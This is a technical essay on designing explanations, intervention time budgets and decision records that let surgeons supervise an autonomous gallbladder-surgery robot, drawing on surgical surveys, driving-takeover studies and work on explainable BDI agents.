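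*Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 53 surgeons in 19 countries, 21 of whom were still in training. The surgeons looked at still images from robot-assisted operations on the oesophagus, with and without an AI overlay, and rated the usefulness of five functions from 1 to 5.

| Function | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
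| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Guidance from a vision-language model, which can discuss an image in words | 3.94 |
| Help with decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the current step | 3.36 |

The high rating for anatomy supports putting the identity of the tube at the top of the robot's list. The low rating for step recognition probably does not apply to supervised autonomy. Operating surgeons already know which step they are on, so they gain little from a label. A supervising surgeon needs to know which step the robot is on, and in the rabbit experiments the robot's own estimate of the phase was usually wrong. Help with decisions may be similarly underrated, because a supervising surgeon must judge decisions the robot has already made.

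The sample may also have favoured surgeons interested in new technology, because the researchers recruited at a course on minimally invasive surgery and asked participants to pass the survey on. Of the 53 surgeons, 42 had never used an AI tool during an operation, so many had to imagine what they were rating.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such preferences. For *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed 20 operating-room staff in Canada and the United States, including ten surgeons and two surgical trainees. Participants first watched videos of GoNoGoNet, software that colours the safe and unsafe zones for dissection during gallbladder removal, so that they had something specific to discuss.

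The surgeons disagreed about how much to see. Some wanted the overlay on all the time, others only for a quick check, and others only near danger. One wanted to see only zones that the software had marked with at least 90% confidence, while others preferred an intermediate yellow zone that would prompt them to slow down. The surgeons worried that irrelevant information would distract them, and one asked whether a surgeon might injure the bile duct after false reassurance from a "go" zone. For the gallbladder robot, this suggests that the list of questions could stay the same for every surgeon while the display varies. However, the 90% setting would be risky in a supervised robot because it would hide the structures the software is unsure about, which should make the surgeon intervene.

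A study outside surgery helps explain what makes an answer convincing. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians using an AI system to estimate infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers first supplied predictions without explanations, to find out what the clinicians would ask. They expected requests for technical explanations of how the system worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its output with their own judgement. When they disagreed about an infant the system had given an 8% risk, they went straight to the 30 seconds where it had indicated higher risk and checked their own observations against what it had detected.

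The critical view of safety already gives surgeons a shared basis for such a comparison. *The FIX Benchmark* describes this view as something surgeons often need in an explanation. If the robot points to the two structures entering the gallbladder, and to the liver behind them, the surgeon can check them on the screen.

### The questions at the gallbladder

The table below applies this to the constructed case. The answers are examples of what the robot could convey, and a real robot might show much of it as outlines and markers on the camera image.

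| Decision | Question | Good answer | Useless answer | Data the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it continue | Which tube will the robot clip, and what shows that it is the cystic duct? | "Cystic duct, outlined in green. Only two structures enter the gallbladder. Triangle clear, liver visible behind." | "Target confirmed. Confidence 0.97." | An outline and label for each structure; the status of each condition of the critical view, with the images that support it |
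| Slow it down | What is uncertain, and would another look help? | "Fat hides the back of the artery. Turning the gallbladder left should expose it." | "Caution: low confidence." | Separate confidence for each structure; the cause of the doubt; camera or grasper movements that might reduce it |
| Correct it | Why place the clip here and not nearer the gallbladder? | "The duct widens there. More than 3 mm closer, the clip would not close across it." | "This position has the lowest cost." | Clip positions considered; the limit that ruled out each one; a way to accept a change and plan again |
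| Stop it | What happens next, and is it safe to stop now? | "Next, the scissors cut between the second and third clips. This cannot be undone. Stopping now leaves the blades open and clear of the duct." | "Executing step 7 of 12." | The next action and its expected result; the point of no return; a safe resting position for each instrument |
| Take over | What has the robot finished, and what is it holding? | "Three clips on the duct, not yet cut. Artery untouched. Grasper pulling the gallbladder upwards." | "Manual control active." | Completed and unfinished steps; the position and grip of each instrument; any clip whose closure is unconfirmed |

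The useless answers could all be true, but the surgeon would make the same decision without them. "Step 7 of 12" helps only a surgeon who has memorised the robot's numbering, and "lowest cost" doesn't show what the planner was avoiding. The good answers give the surgeon something to look at, object to or act on.

The confidence figure does not identify the tube, but it is the most tempting of the useless answers because it looks precise. People are also bad at interpreting such numbers. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although it raises the odds of being right from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, but acknowledge that research has not settled the best way to show uncertainty.

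They also advise presenting outcomes in military settings as chances of success, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That advice may be wrong for gallbladder surgery. A surgeon who is told there is a 99.5% chance that the tube is the cystic duct may relax, whereas mentioning a 1 in 200 chance of cutting the main bile duct reminds the surgeon of the injury that supervision is meant to prevent.

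The table is a designer's first draft, and surgeons would have to correct it. Goal-directed task analysis normally draws on people who already do the job, but nobody supervises this robot yet. Designers could come closest by having surgeons supervise a simulated robot and recording their questions, much as the developers of the cerebral palsy system withheld explanations and recorded what people asked. Once the list is settled, testers can pause the simulation and ask the surgeon the questions on it, as Sanneman and Shah propose.

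### What the robot can leave out

The robot's software holds far more information than the table calls for, including the angle of every joint, the current in every motor and the activity inside its neural networks. Surgeons do not need this information during the operation because none of their five decisions depends on it. A surgeon who learned that the elbow joint was at 41 degrees would not know whether that was good or bad, or what angle to ask for instead.

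Sanneman and Shah warn that excessive or irrelevant detail can confuse people and add to their workload. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reviews a simulated convoy task in which giving a reason for each route change improved people's choices. Adding just the age of the report behind each reason, which was hard to interpret, cancelled the benefit.

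An item's relevance can change during an operation. As an arm nears a joint limit like the one that stopped the robot in the fourth rabbit, its joint angles start to affect the surgeon's decision whether to take over. The surgeon still needs only the consequence, such as "The arm may not reach the artery from here." The robot should record the angles without displaying them, because an engineer who later investigates the stop will need them.

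Surgeons should get other information before the operation. One of the surgeons whom Lia and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the developers had trained the algorithm, on which data, and how they had validated it. These are reasonable questions, but the answers are the same for every patient, so training can cover them. However, if a patient falls outside what the developers tested, the surgeon should know that before the first clip.

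## Working out how much time the surgeon has, and when the robot should speak

An explanation can only prevent harm if the surgeon still has time to act on it. That time is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a wrong action to the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any more. Within the window, the surgeon has to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the robot has to stop. The designers therefore have a time budget to meet:

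*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + stopping ≤ intervention window*

Suppose the gallbladder robot has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct. The first sign of the mistake is that its clip applier starts moving towards the duct from 20 mm away at 5 mm/s, which gives the surgeon 4 seconds before it arrives and closes. Suppose also that the surgeon takes 1 second to notice, 2.5 to understand, 1 to decide and 0.5 to press the stop control, and that the robot takes 0.2 seconds to stop. These illustrative times add up to 5.2 seconds, so the clip closes before the robot can stop.

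The designers can make up the missing 1.2 seconds in three ways. The robot can announce its target 1.2 seconds before it sets off. It can approach at about 3.8 mm/s, so the same 20 mm takes just over 5.2 seconds. Or it can stop at a hold point, a place in the task where it waits for the surgeon to approve the next action, however long the decision takes.

The robot places six clips and makes two cuts, so slowing all eight approaches would add only about ten seconds to the operation. An earlier announcement adds no time if the robot can make it while finishing the previous step, but a robot that works out each movement as it goes may not have computed its target by then. Neither solution leaves any margin, so both depend heavily on how long surgeons really take.

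### How long people take to step in

Most measurements of this kind come from driving studies, one of which used surgical equipment. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator by fitting a steering wheel to its hand controls. Fifteen licensed drivers, none of them surgeons, kept their heads outside the console and typed text messages while the car drove itself. An alarm sounded 3 seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who was safely on the pavement in half the scenarios.

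The drivers took 2.82 seconds on average to respond when they went on to hit something, usually the kerb, and 2.7 seconds when they did not, so response speed made hardly any difference. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers who knew more about their surroundings had fewer collisions. This evidence is weak, because there were few participants and the link did not appear in the first two scenarios. But it suggests that getting the surgeon to respond faster helps little if the surgeon hasn't yet understood the scene.

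Driving studies also show how much takeover times vary. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and that people busy with another task took longer. The researchers advised designers to accommodate the full range, not just the average.

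Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on handing control between car and driver in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. One analysis they cite covers 520 cases from the literature, with mean takeover times that ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. They calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from the records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Simulator results may therefore differ a lot from behaviour in a real machine. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses.

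The time limit is much harder to meet if the surgeon sometimes takes far longer than usual. Suppose the surgeon's four steps take a median of 5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed times, with a spread parameter of 0.4. Then 95% of cases take no more than 5 × e^(1.645 × 0.4), or about 9.7 seconds. Adding the robot's stopping time brings this to about 9.9 seconds. The robot would have to announce its target almost 6 seconds before setting off, or slow to 2 mm/s, and the surgeon would still respond too late in one case in twenty.

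Drivers can also use up some of the extra time by responding more slowly. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, lengthening the warning from 5 to 7 seconds raised the mean takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. Drivers may also treat a very early warning as a false alarm. The review recommends predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. Across the studies it compares, the suggested warning times left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

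### What does not carry over from driving

The biggest difference is that most takeover studies time people from an alarm or a spoken request, but a robot that misidentifies a duct with high confidence gives no alarm. The surgeon has to notice the mistake unprompted, and the usual takeover times don't include how long that takes.

Driving on real roads is closer to the surgeon's situation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. However, the records don't show how long the driver took to notice the problem.

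Drivers also have to keep driving after they take over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to impact was lower in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before. Stopping a surgical robot is simpler, because a stopped instrument gets no closer to the duct. The surgeon may need a smaller time buffer to stop the robot than a driver needs to take over a car. That doesn't apply to taking over while the grasper is pulling on the gallbladder, so stopping and taking over should have separate time budgets.

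A surgeon probably needs longer than a driver to understand a problem, because two ducts under a layer of fat are harder to make out than a pedestrian in the road. Unlike a driver who is typing a message, a supervising surgeon should already be watching the instruments. But a surgeon absorbed in the console picture could be slower to respond to a warning from the bedside team.

Experience may not make people step in sooner. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and step in when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. Only five participants were experienced. Waiting made sense in a tunnel, where a stuck robot mainly loses time, but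 waiting at the bile duct would use up the intervention window.

Designers will have to measure surgeons directly, and they should time each step of the surgeon's response separately. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* distinguishes between how long a driver takes to look back at the road, to press a button and to take conscious control. For the gallbladder robot, an eye tracker could record when the surgeon looks at the wrong tube, and the console could record when the surgeon presses stop.

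The physical reaction is only a small part of the total time. In *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation*, Labunskas, Dambrauskas and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to move a wire as soon as they sensed a signal. When the volunteers could see lights and feel the wire move, they took 227 milliseconds on average. The researchers excluded 16 of the 105 volunteers because their times were far from the average, perhaps because they had lost concentration. That is reasonable in a study of normal reactions, but the time allowed for a supervising surgeon to respond has to account for such lapses.

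The robot's 0.2 seconds also needs measuring, since it includes both the delay before the robot responds and the time its arm takes to halt. *XR Prototyping of Mixed Reality Visualizations (2024)* cites findings that users of remotely controlled robots felt safe with a control delay below 200 milliseconds and found delays of 400 to 500 milliseconds tiring. Even a delay that feels safe uses up part of the window. If the surgeon supervises from another hospital, the network delays both the picture and the stop command.

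### Before, during or after the action

The timing of explanations has also been tested mostly in cars. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) put 32 people through four drives in a simulated automated car. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In the others, it explained each unexpected action 7 seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or explained it beforehand and then asked for permission.

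People gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained beforehand without asking permission. The average rating for explanations before and after the action was no higher than the rating for silence. The four conditions did not differ significantly in anxiety or mental workload. *Explainable robotic systems (2020)* describes another driving experiment, which compared explanations 7 seconds before, 1 second before and 7 seconds after an action. People understood the earlier explanations better.

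These results favour speaking first, but they don't show that people catch more errors that way. The car's actions in Du and colleagues' experiment were all reasonable, and nobody took over, because the researchers had told them not to. The time budget is the better argument for speaking first, since the surgeon can't prevent a cut that the robot explains only afterwards.

An explanation that comes too late for one action may still help the surgeon decide whether to allow the next. For example, a report that the first clip has not closed fully could stop the surgeon from allowing a cut that depends on that clip. The robot should therefore report the result of each step that a later, riskier step relies on.

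A running commentary during the action is harder to justify. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews driving research in which continuous explanations overloaded drivers and distracted them from their main task. Passengers in another study preferred explanations in risky situations to constant ones. While the clip applier is moving, the robot could keep its target outlined and speak only if something changes, such as its target or confidence, or if an expected result fails to appear.

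### Speaking unasked and answering on request

A robot that speaks only when asked interrupts the surgeon less, but the surgeon will ask about some mistakes more readily than others. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots (2025)* reports that people wanted more explanation from a household robot the more its behaviour surprised them. A surgeon would probably ask why a grasper was moving away from the gallbladder, but might not question a smooth approach to the wrong duct.

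The robot could instead speak up whenever it is uncertain. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification (2025)* distinguishes systems in which the robot asks for help from those in which the human decides when to intervene. In the latter, the human must constantly monitor the robot and accurately predict its next move. A robot that asks for help relieves the surgeon of some of this work, but it won't ask when it is confident and wrong.

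The gallbladder robot should ask for help when it is uncertain and answer questions at any time. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that their tunnel robot needs to do both. Before any action that could cause serious harm, the gallbladder robot should also announce the target and the action, however confident it is.

*Explainable Autonomous Robots (2021)* suggests that it is probably better to explain later if the user is occupied with something important. It also proposes that the robot plan an explanation as it would any other action. The gallbladder robot would then plan the clip and its explanation together. If the surgeon is dealing with bleeding elsewhere, the robot can postpone the explanation, but then it must postpone the clip too.

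### How much detail fits

A longer explanation may help the surgeon understand more, but it also takes longer to absorb. Du and colleagues cite a 2015 driving experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers felt best about a car that explained only why it acted. They drove most safely when it explained both why and how, and least safely when it explained only how. Asking surgeons which explanation they like best could therefore lead designers to choose the wrong one.

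Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe the trade-off mathematically. They start from a method that looks for the simplified message *Z* that maximises

*I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)*

Here *X* is the full detail, *Y* is what the person needs to work out, and *Z* is the message. *I(Y;Z)* measures, in bits, how much the message reveals about *Y*, and *I(X;Z)* measures how much of the full detail it keeps. The number β sets the penalty for detail, so a larger β leads to simpler messages.

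Suppose the clip could go in any of 16 equally likely positions, of which eight are safe, four are unsafe and four are uncertain. Naming the exact position takes 4 bits. Naming only its category takes 1.5 bits, and the surgeon loses nothing if the decision depends only on the category. Merging "unsafe" and "uncertain" into a single warning reduces the message to 1 bit, but the surgeon can no longer tell whether another look might help.

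Sanneman and colleagues tested these ideas with explanations of reward functions, which define what an artificial agent is trying to achieve. The explanations covered two tasks, moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples. More complex explanations were associated with higher workload in both tasks. Explanations that distorted the reward more were associated with poorer understanding of the features behind it. They were also associated with poorer understanding of how the agent should behave, but only in the grid task. The colour task had more complicated pictures, so the way a message looks may matter as well as how much it contains.

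Participants in the study rated their workload on a questionnaire, so the results don't give designers a time budget in seconds. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) is more directly relevant because its user study found that people understood explanations of a robot's plan faster when the explanations were selective. The household-robot study similarly found that people preferred concise answers giving the robot's intention and the circumstances behind it. "Clipping here because the duct widens further on" would fit that pattern.

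How much the robot should explain also depends on the surgeon. Paleja and colleagues found that explanations could make experts perform worse, so designers can't assume that an experienced surgeon will ignore unnecessary ones.

### Speech, overlay and touch

Speech reaches a surgeon who is looking away from the screen, but it is slow. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, "Clipping cystic duct" takes 1.2 seconds. The 16-word answer in the earlier table of questions, which also describes the critical view, takes over 6 seconds, longer than the whole budget in the example. Speech also competes with the team's conversation. In one of the driving studies that Atakishiyev and colleagues review, people liked sound for situations that called for a reaction but found it disturbing in the long run.

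An overlay on the camera picture can show the target at once, where the surgeon is already looking. Cho and colleagues describe a system for placing screws in the spine. It displays the planned path and lets the surgeon adjust it during the operation. They also suggest using a virtual copy of the robot and the patient to preview the robot's movements. In gallbladder surgery, the overlay would have to follow soft tissue accurately, because a shift of a few millimetres could put it on the wrong duct.

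Touch suits simple signals such as "look now" or "stop", but it can't easily explain why the robot chose a tube. In the experiment by Labunskas and colleagues, adding touch to a visual signal saved 40 milliseconds, during which the clip applier would move 0.2 mm. The combination was no faster than sound, and a vibration felt through the other hand was slower. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes a surgical robot with touch feedback. Even if the result is accurate, the saving is tiny compared with the seconds that understanding can take.

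Combining channels may work better than choosing one. Cho and colleagues report on a spine-drilling system that combined an overlay with touch feedback and a model of where the surgeon was looking. The system outperformed both the surgeon alone and the robot alone. However, the surgeon and robot shared control of the drill, so the result may not apply to a surgeon who only watches. The result also doesn't show which part of the combination helped.

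The gallbladder robot could sensibly outline the target on the surgeon's display, announce its next action in a few words and use a distinct sound for urgent warnings. The da Vinci console already detects whether the surgeon's head is in position, and the robot could use a similar sensor to pause if the surgeon looks away before it places a clip.

### Choosing between an announcement, a full answer and a hold point

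A hold point takes the time pressure off the surgeon, but the robot should save hold points for actions where a mistake could do lasting harm. People in Du and colleagues' experiment preferred the car that explained beforehand and went ahead to the car that asked permission, which they also rated as less intelligent. A surgeon who has to approve every small movement may also start pressing the button without looking.

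In gallbladder removal, three requests for approval may be enough: before the first clip, before cutting the duct and before cutting the artery. At the first request, the surgeon would confirm which tube is the duct and which is the artery. That approval could cover all six clips as long as the view and the robot's identification stay the same. If either changes, the robot should stop and ask again. Lee and colleagues describe something similar for level 4 robots, which may ask the surgeon to intervene when uncertainty exceeds a safe limit.

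The robot must never treat silence as approval. It could also ask the surgeon to mark the duct on the screen, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than pressing "yes".

The designers can then choose based on whether the surgeon could undo the action and how long the intervention window is. They should compare the window with the time slower surgeons need, not the average time.

| Can the surgeon undo the action? | Time available | What the robot should do | Example |
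|---|---|---|---|
| No, or not without possible damage | Any, if waiting is safe | Wait at a hold point and show the full answer | Cutting the duct |
| Yes | Enough to take in the reasons | Announce the action, and give a full answer if the surgeon asks or the robot is uncertain | Turning the gallbladder to see behind the artery |
| Yes | Enough only for a few words | Give a short announcement | Moving the grasper to a new grip |
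| Yes | Too little even for that | Slow down or announce earlier, and otherwise wait | A quick movement close to the bile duct |

The exception is when waiting would harm the patient. If the artery starts to bleed, the robot should say so in a few words, hold its instruments steady and let the surgeon take over. The team should agree on this before the operation, in line with Marano and colleagues' proposal to declare the handover plan, failure modes and override rights of every automated function.

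## Recording decisions so that they can be explained

Video of the gallbladder robot placing a clip shows where the clip went but not why. Suppose the clip sits 2 mm further along the duct than the surgeon would have put it. The robot may have been avoiding a wider stretch of duct or leaving room for the scissors, and the video would look the same either way. If the software discarded the reason as soon as the arm moved, any later explanation is a guess, even one from the robot itself.

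Engineers cannot reliably recover the reason for a decision by running the software again on the same inputs. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) explains that some decision-making programs choose at random between options, and that the order in which parallel parts of a program run can vary, so the same inputs may lead to a different decision. The robot therefore has to store its reasons while it works.

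### Content, memory and retrieval

Langley and colleagues, who set out the four abilities of an explaining agent, also say its software needs content that people can understand, a memory of episodes, and a way to retrieve answers from that memory.

To record its decisions in an understandable form, the software needs terms for the objects, relations and activities people talk about, such as "cystic duct", "enters the gallbladder" and "place clip". It also needs a notation for the options it had, the one it selected and the criteria it used. Some of this vocabulary already exists for gallbladder surgery. *ImitateCholec*, a public collection of over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body, divides clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. *MiDAS* (Weerasinghe, Roodabeh and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks as four actions (grasp, apply clip, go back and cut) repeated on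 a left and a right tube. Any surgeon would understand the actions, but "left tube" doesn't show which tube the robot has identified as the cystic duct, so the designers would have to add the anatomical names.

The episodic memory stores particular events rather than general knowledge about gallbladders. Langley and colleagues want it to cover the states and actions the agent considered while planning, its reasons for choosing some alternatives over others, what happened when it carried out the plan, and any anomaly that made it change the plan. They compare this record to the "think-aloud protocols" that Newell and Simon collected from people solving problems. A robot's record could be more accurate than these because the software can store the exact values it compared.

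Retrieval means interpreting a question, finding the relevant part of the memory and reporting it in familiar terms. Early systems applied grammar rules to a log, whereas some recent ones use a language model to search a layered memory, as *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes. Rules produce stiff sentences but add nothing that isn't in the log. A language model can handle more phrasings of a question but might give a plausible but false reason for the robot's action. Since designers can list the surgeon's main questions in advance, rules may be good enough for the gallbladder robot.

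The software should also retrieve much less than it stores. In the household-robot study, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, explanations that gave only the key circumstances behind an action scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for long lists of the robot's current beliefs. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found that in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

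### Belief-desire-intention agents

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, an established design for decision-making software, makes such records fairly easy to produce. It stores beliefs, which are statements about itself and its surroundings that may be incomplete or wrong; desires, which are its long-term goals; and intentions, which are the goals it is pursuing now and the plans it has chosen for them. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reports that such an agent typically logs its past mental states and actions, and that an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals for an explanation from this log.

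Programmers usually write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a context condition that must hold, and a body, which lists the steps. A plan for the third clip on the cystic duct could look like this:

- **Trigger:** the agent adopts the goal of closing the duct on the gallbladder side.
- **Context condition:** the first two clips have closed, and the duct is narrow enough for a clip.
- **Body:** move the clip applier into position, close the jaws, check the clip, back away.

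When the trigger occurs, the agent checks the context condition against its beliefs. If the condition holds, the agent can adopt the plan as an intention.

*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that logs each change of belief, condition that held, choice of plan and action as it happens. To explain an action, the software searches backwards through the log for the most recent choice of a plan that contained it. It then looks for the belief that satisfied the plan's condition and the event that triggered the plan, and stops there unless the user asks for more.

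For the third clip, the search would go from "closed the jaws" to "chose the plan for the gallbladder side", then to "the duct is 4 mm wide here". If the surgeon asked why the robot believed that, the software would give the measurement behind it. An agent may pursue several intentions at once, so each is numbered to keep the software from attaching a reason to the wrong one. A dictionary written for the application translates program terms into ordinary sentences.

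The prototype handled tutorial programs and a program that chooses routes for an unmanned aircraft inspecting an oil rig. The aircraft program's developers thought its users would find the explanations useful, but Koeman and colleagues had not yet tested them on those users. The work shows that software can extract reasons from a trace, but not that the reasons help anyone.

To explain a choice between several plans, the software also needs a record of which conditions held for the plans it did not choose. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann if she is there, or from a shop if it has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Part of the reason is that Ann was out, which ruled out her office. The shop was possible, but the agent preferred the kitchen. A log of the actions alone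 would look the same if Ann had been in and the agent had preferred kitchen coffee to hers, so it could not show whether her office was ruled out or less preferred.

Sometimes the robot chooses an option without preferring it to the others. In the programming language Koeman and colleagues used, the agent by default takes the first available plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If the gallbladder robot chose a clip position that way, its record should include that fact, even if a surgeon would find it unimpressive.

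### A central executive and an explainer

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) designed a whole robot around this kind of agent but left the implementation to future work.

In this design, all of the robot's information passes through a central executive made up of a BDI agent and an explainer. The agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. The explainer stores the raw sensor information, the beliefs the agent formed from it, and which plan the agent chose and why, and uses these records to answer questions. The design restricts neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images, so the explainer can always read how the plan was chosen.

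The paper gives the example of a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. The rover takes radiation readings at set waypoints and must keep a minimum distance from the steel drums. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, its sensors detect an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer has the sensor reading, the belief that something was in the way and the resulting change of plan. It can answer that there was an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It could also show a picture of the obstacle so that the operator could check whether the rover was right.

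The explainer uses a "dry run" to answer questions about what the rover can't do. Suppose a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The explainer instructs the agent to go there, and the agent reasons about the instruction as usual. No plan succeeds, and the explainer reports that the map puts X closer to a drum than the rules allow. Luckcuck and colleagues expect that engineers would have to modify the agent so that the explainer can start the agent's reasoning for a single instruction.

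A dry run would be useful during gallbladder surgery because a record can't contain options that the robot never considered. If the surgeon asks why the robot can't put an extra clip on the side of the duct that stays in the body, a dry run might show that this would leave too little room for the scissors. Engineers would have to prevent dry-run commands from reaching the robot's arms.

The dry run relies on the robot's beliefs, however, so if the robot has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the dry run will not reveal that clipping it is a mistake. These beliefs also change over time, so to explain a decision it made a minute ago, the robot needs the beliefs it held then. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker's method can restore them by recording every change and undoing the changes one by one. In their tests, stepping back through a whole one-minute run took about half a second.

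### A decision record for the third clip

The table shows what the gallbladder robot could store when it decides where to put the third clip on the cystic duct. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | Decision 31, 10:42:16.30 |
| Goal | Close the cystic duct on the gallbladder side, ready for cutting |
| Approval | Surgeon approved the duct, the artery and all six clips at 10:40:52; view and labels unchanged since |
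| Belief 1 | Structure A is the cystic duct. Source: anatomy network, version 4.2, image at 10:42:16.21. Confidence 0.97 |
| Belief 2 | Only two structures enter the gallbladder. Source: same network, images from the front at 10:40:31.07 and from behind at 10:40:44.63. Confidence 0.96 |
| Belief 3 | Clips 1 and 2 have closed fully. Source: jaw sensor, images at 10:41:21.40 and 10:41:58.12. Confidence 0.98 |
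| Belief 4 | The duct is 4 mm wide at the chosen point, 6 mm wide 3 mm closer to the gallbladder, and wider beyond that. Source: stereo camera at 10:42:16.21. Error ±0.5 mm |
| Option A, chosen | Clip 6 mm beyond clip 2 |
| Option B, ruled out | Clip 4 mm closer to the gallbladder. The duct is 7 mm wide there, and the clip closes across 6 mm at most |
| Option C, ruled out | Clip 3 mm closer to clip 2. This leaves 3 mm for the scissors, which need 5 mm |
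| Option D, available but not chosen | Turn the gallbladder and look again |
| Grounds | Option A meets every limit. Rule 12 puts clipping before another look if beliefs 1 to 3 are all above 0.95 |
| Expectation | The clip closes fully across the duct by 10:42:24.00. Confidence 0.96 |
| Result, added afterwards | Jaws closed at 10:42:22.71; jaw sensor and image at 10:42:23.05 show full closure |

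The robot writes every row except the last before the arm moves, so nobody can adjust the expectation later to match the result. If the surgeon asks why the clip isn't nearer the gallbladder, the explainer needs only option B. The answer leaves out the confidence figures, which surgeons may misread, but an investigator would want them. The network's version number also matters, since an update could change how the robot labels the same image.

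The robot should write a record like this for each choice a surgeon might question, such as where to place a clip. Individual motor commands can go into an ordinary log that uses the same clock. A planner may compare thousands of positions for a single clip, but it would be enough to store the best few, plus one example of a position ruled out by each limit.

### One record or several

Sending everything through one component gives the explainer a complete record, but that component can become a bottleneck. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore let components communicate directly if they send the same information to the central executive at the same time. If there is only one record, a crash of the central executive could also end it just before the moment investigators care about most.

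Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose a separate recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. They also want the recorder to help a robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but they admit that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way rule.

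The gallbladder robot could avoid this conflict by keeping two copies of its decision record. The explainer would read a working copy during the operation, and a sealed recorder would receive the same entries and send nothing back. After an injury, investigators could check whether the answers the surgeon heard matched the sealed copy.

### How much to keep

Recording the agent's decisions takes little space if the software stores only what changes. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker measured this with four agents playing a fast-moving computer game. Storing changes, along with the lines of program code responsible, took about 5 MB per agent per minute (roughly 0.3 GB per hour) and cut the total number of decision cycles the agents completed by about 10%. Storing the agents' full state at every cycle took about 390 MB per agent per minute (roughly 23 GB per hour) and cut the total by about 90%.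 A hospital could afford to store either amount, but a robot that makes a tenth as many decisions per minute might respond too slowly to a change in the tissue.

Images need far more space. Two uncompressed high-definition video streams at 30 frames a second come to about 1.3 terabytes an hour. The robot could keep compressed video of the whole operation and uncompressed images only for important moments.

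*Worth Remembering* (2026) suggests one way to choose what to record: its robot memory saves observations when something surprising happens. Saving images at fixed or random times helped with general questions, such as whether the weather was sunny, but made some answers about time and place worse because redundant images complicated the search. Surprise alone is not a sufficient test for surgery, because a robot that confidently approaches the wrong duct detects nothing surprising. The robot should also save uncompressed images for every action the surgeon could not undo.

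The robot's recorder should also keep the entire operation. Flight recorders keep the latest 17 to 25 hours and overwrite the rest, while some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Thirty seconds may be enough to reconstruct a car crash, but the gallbladder robot may identify the duct several minutes before it cuts, so a recording that short could miss the identification.

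### Matching the clocks

The camera, the arms and the planning software may run on different computers with different clocks. If the clocks disagree, the record can pair a decision with the wrong camera image. In *A surgical dataset from the da Vinci Research Kit for task automation* (2021), the motion data have timestamps in milliseconds, but the clock visible in the video shows only whole seconds. Someone who reads the time from a single frame could be off by almost a second. In that time, a clip applier moving at 5 mm/s travels nearly 5 mm.

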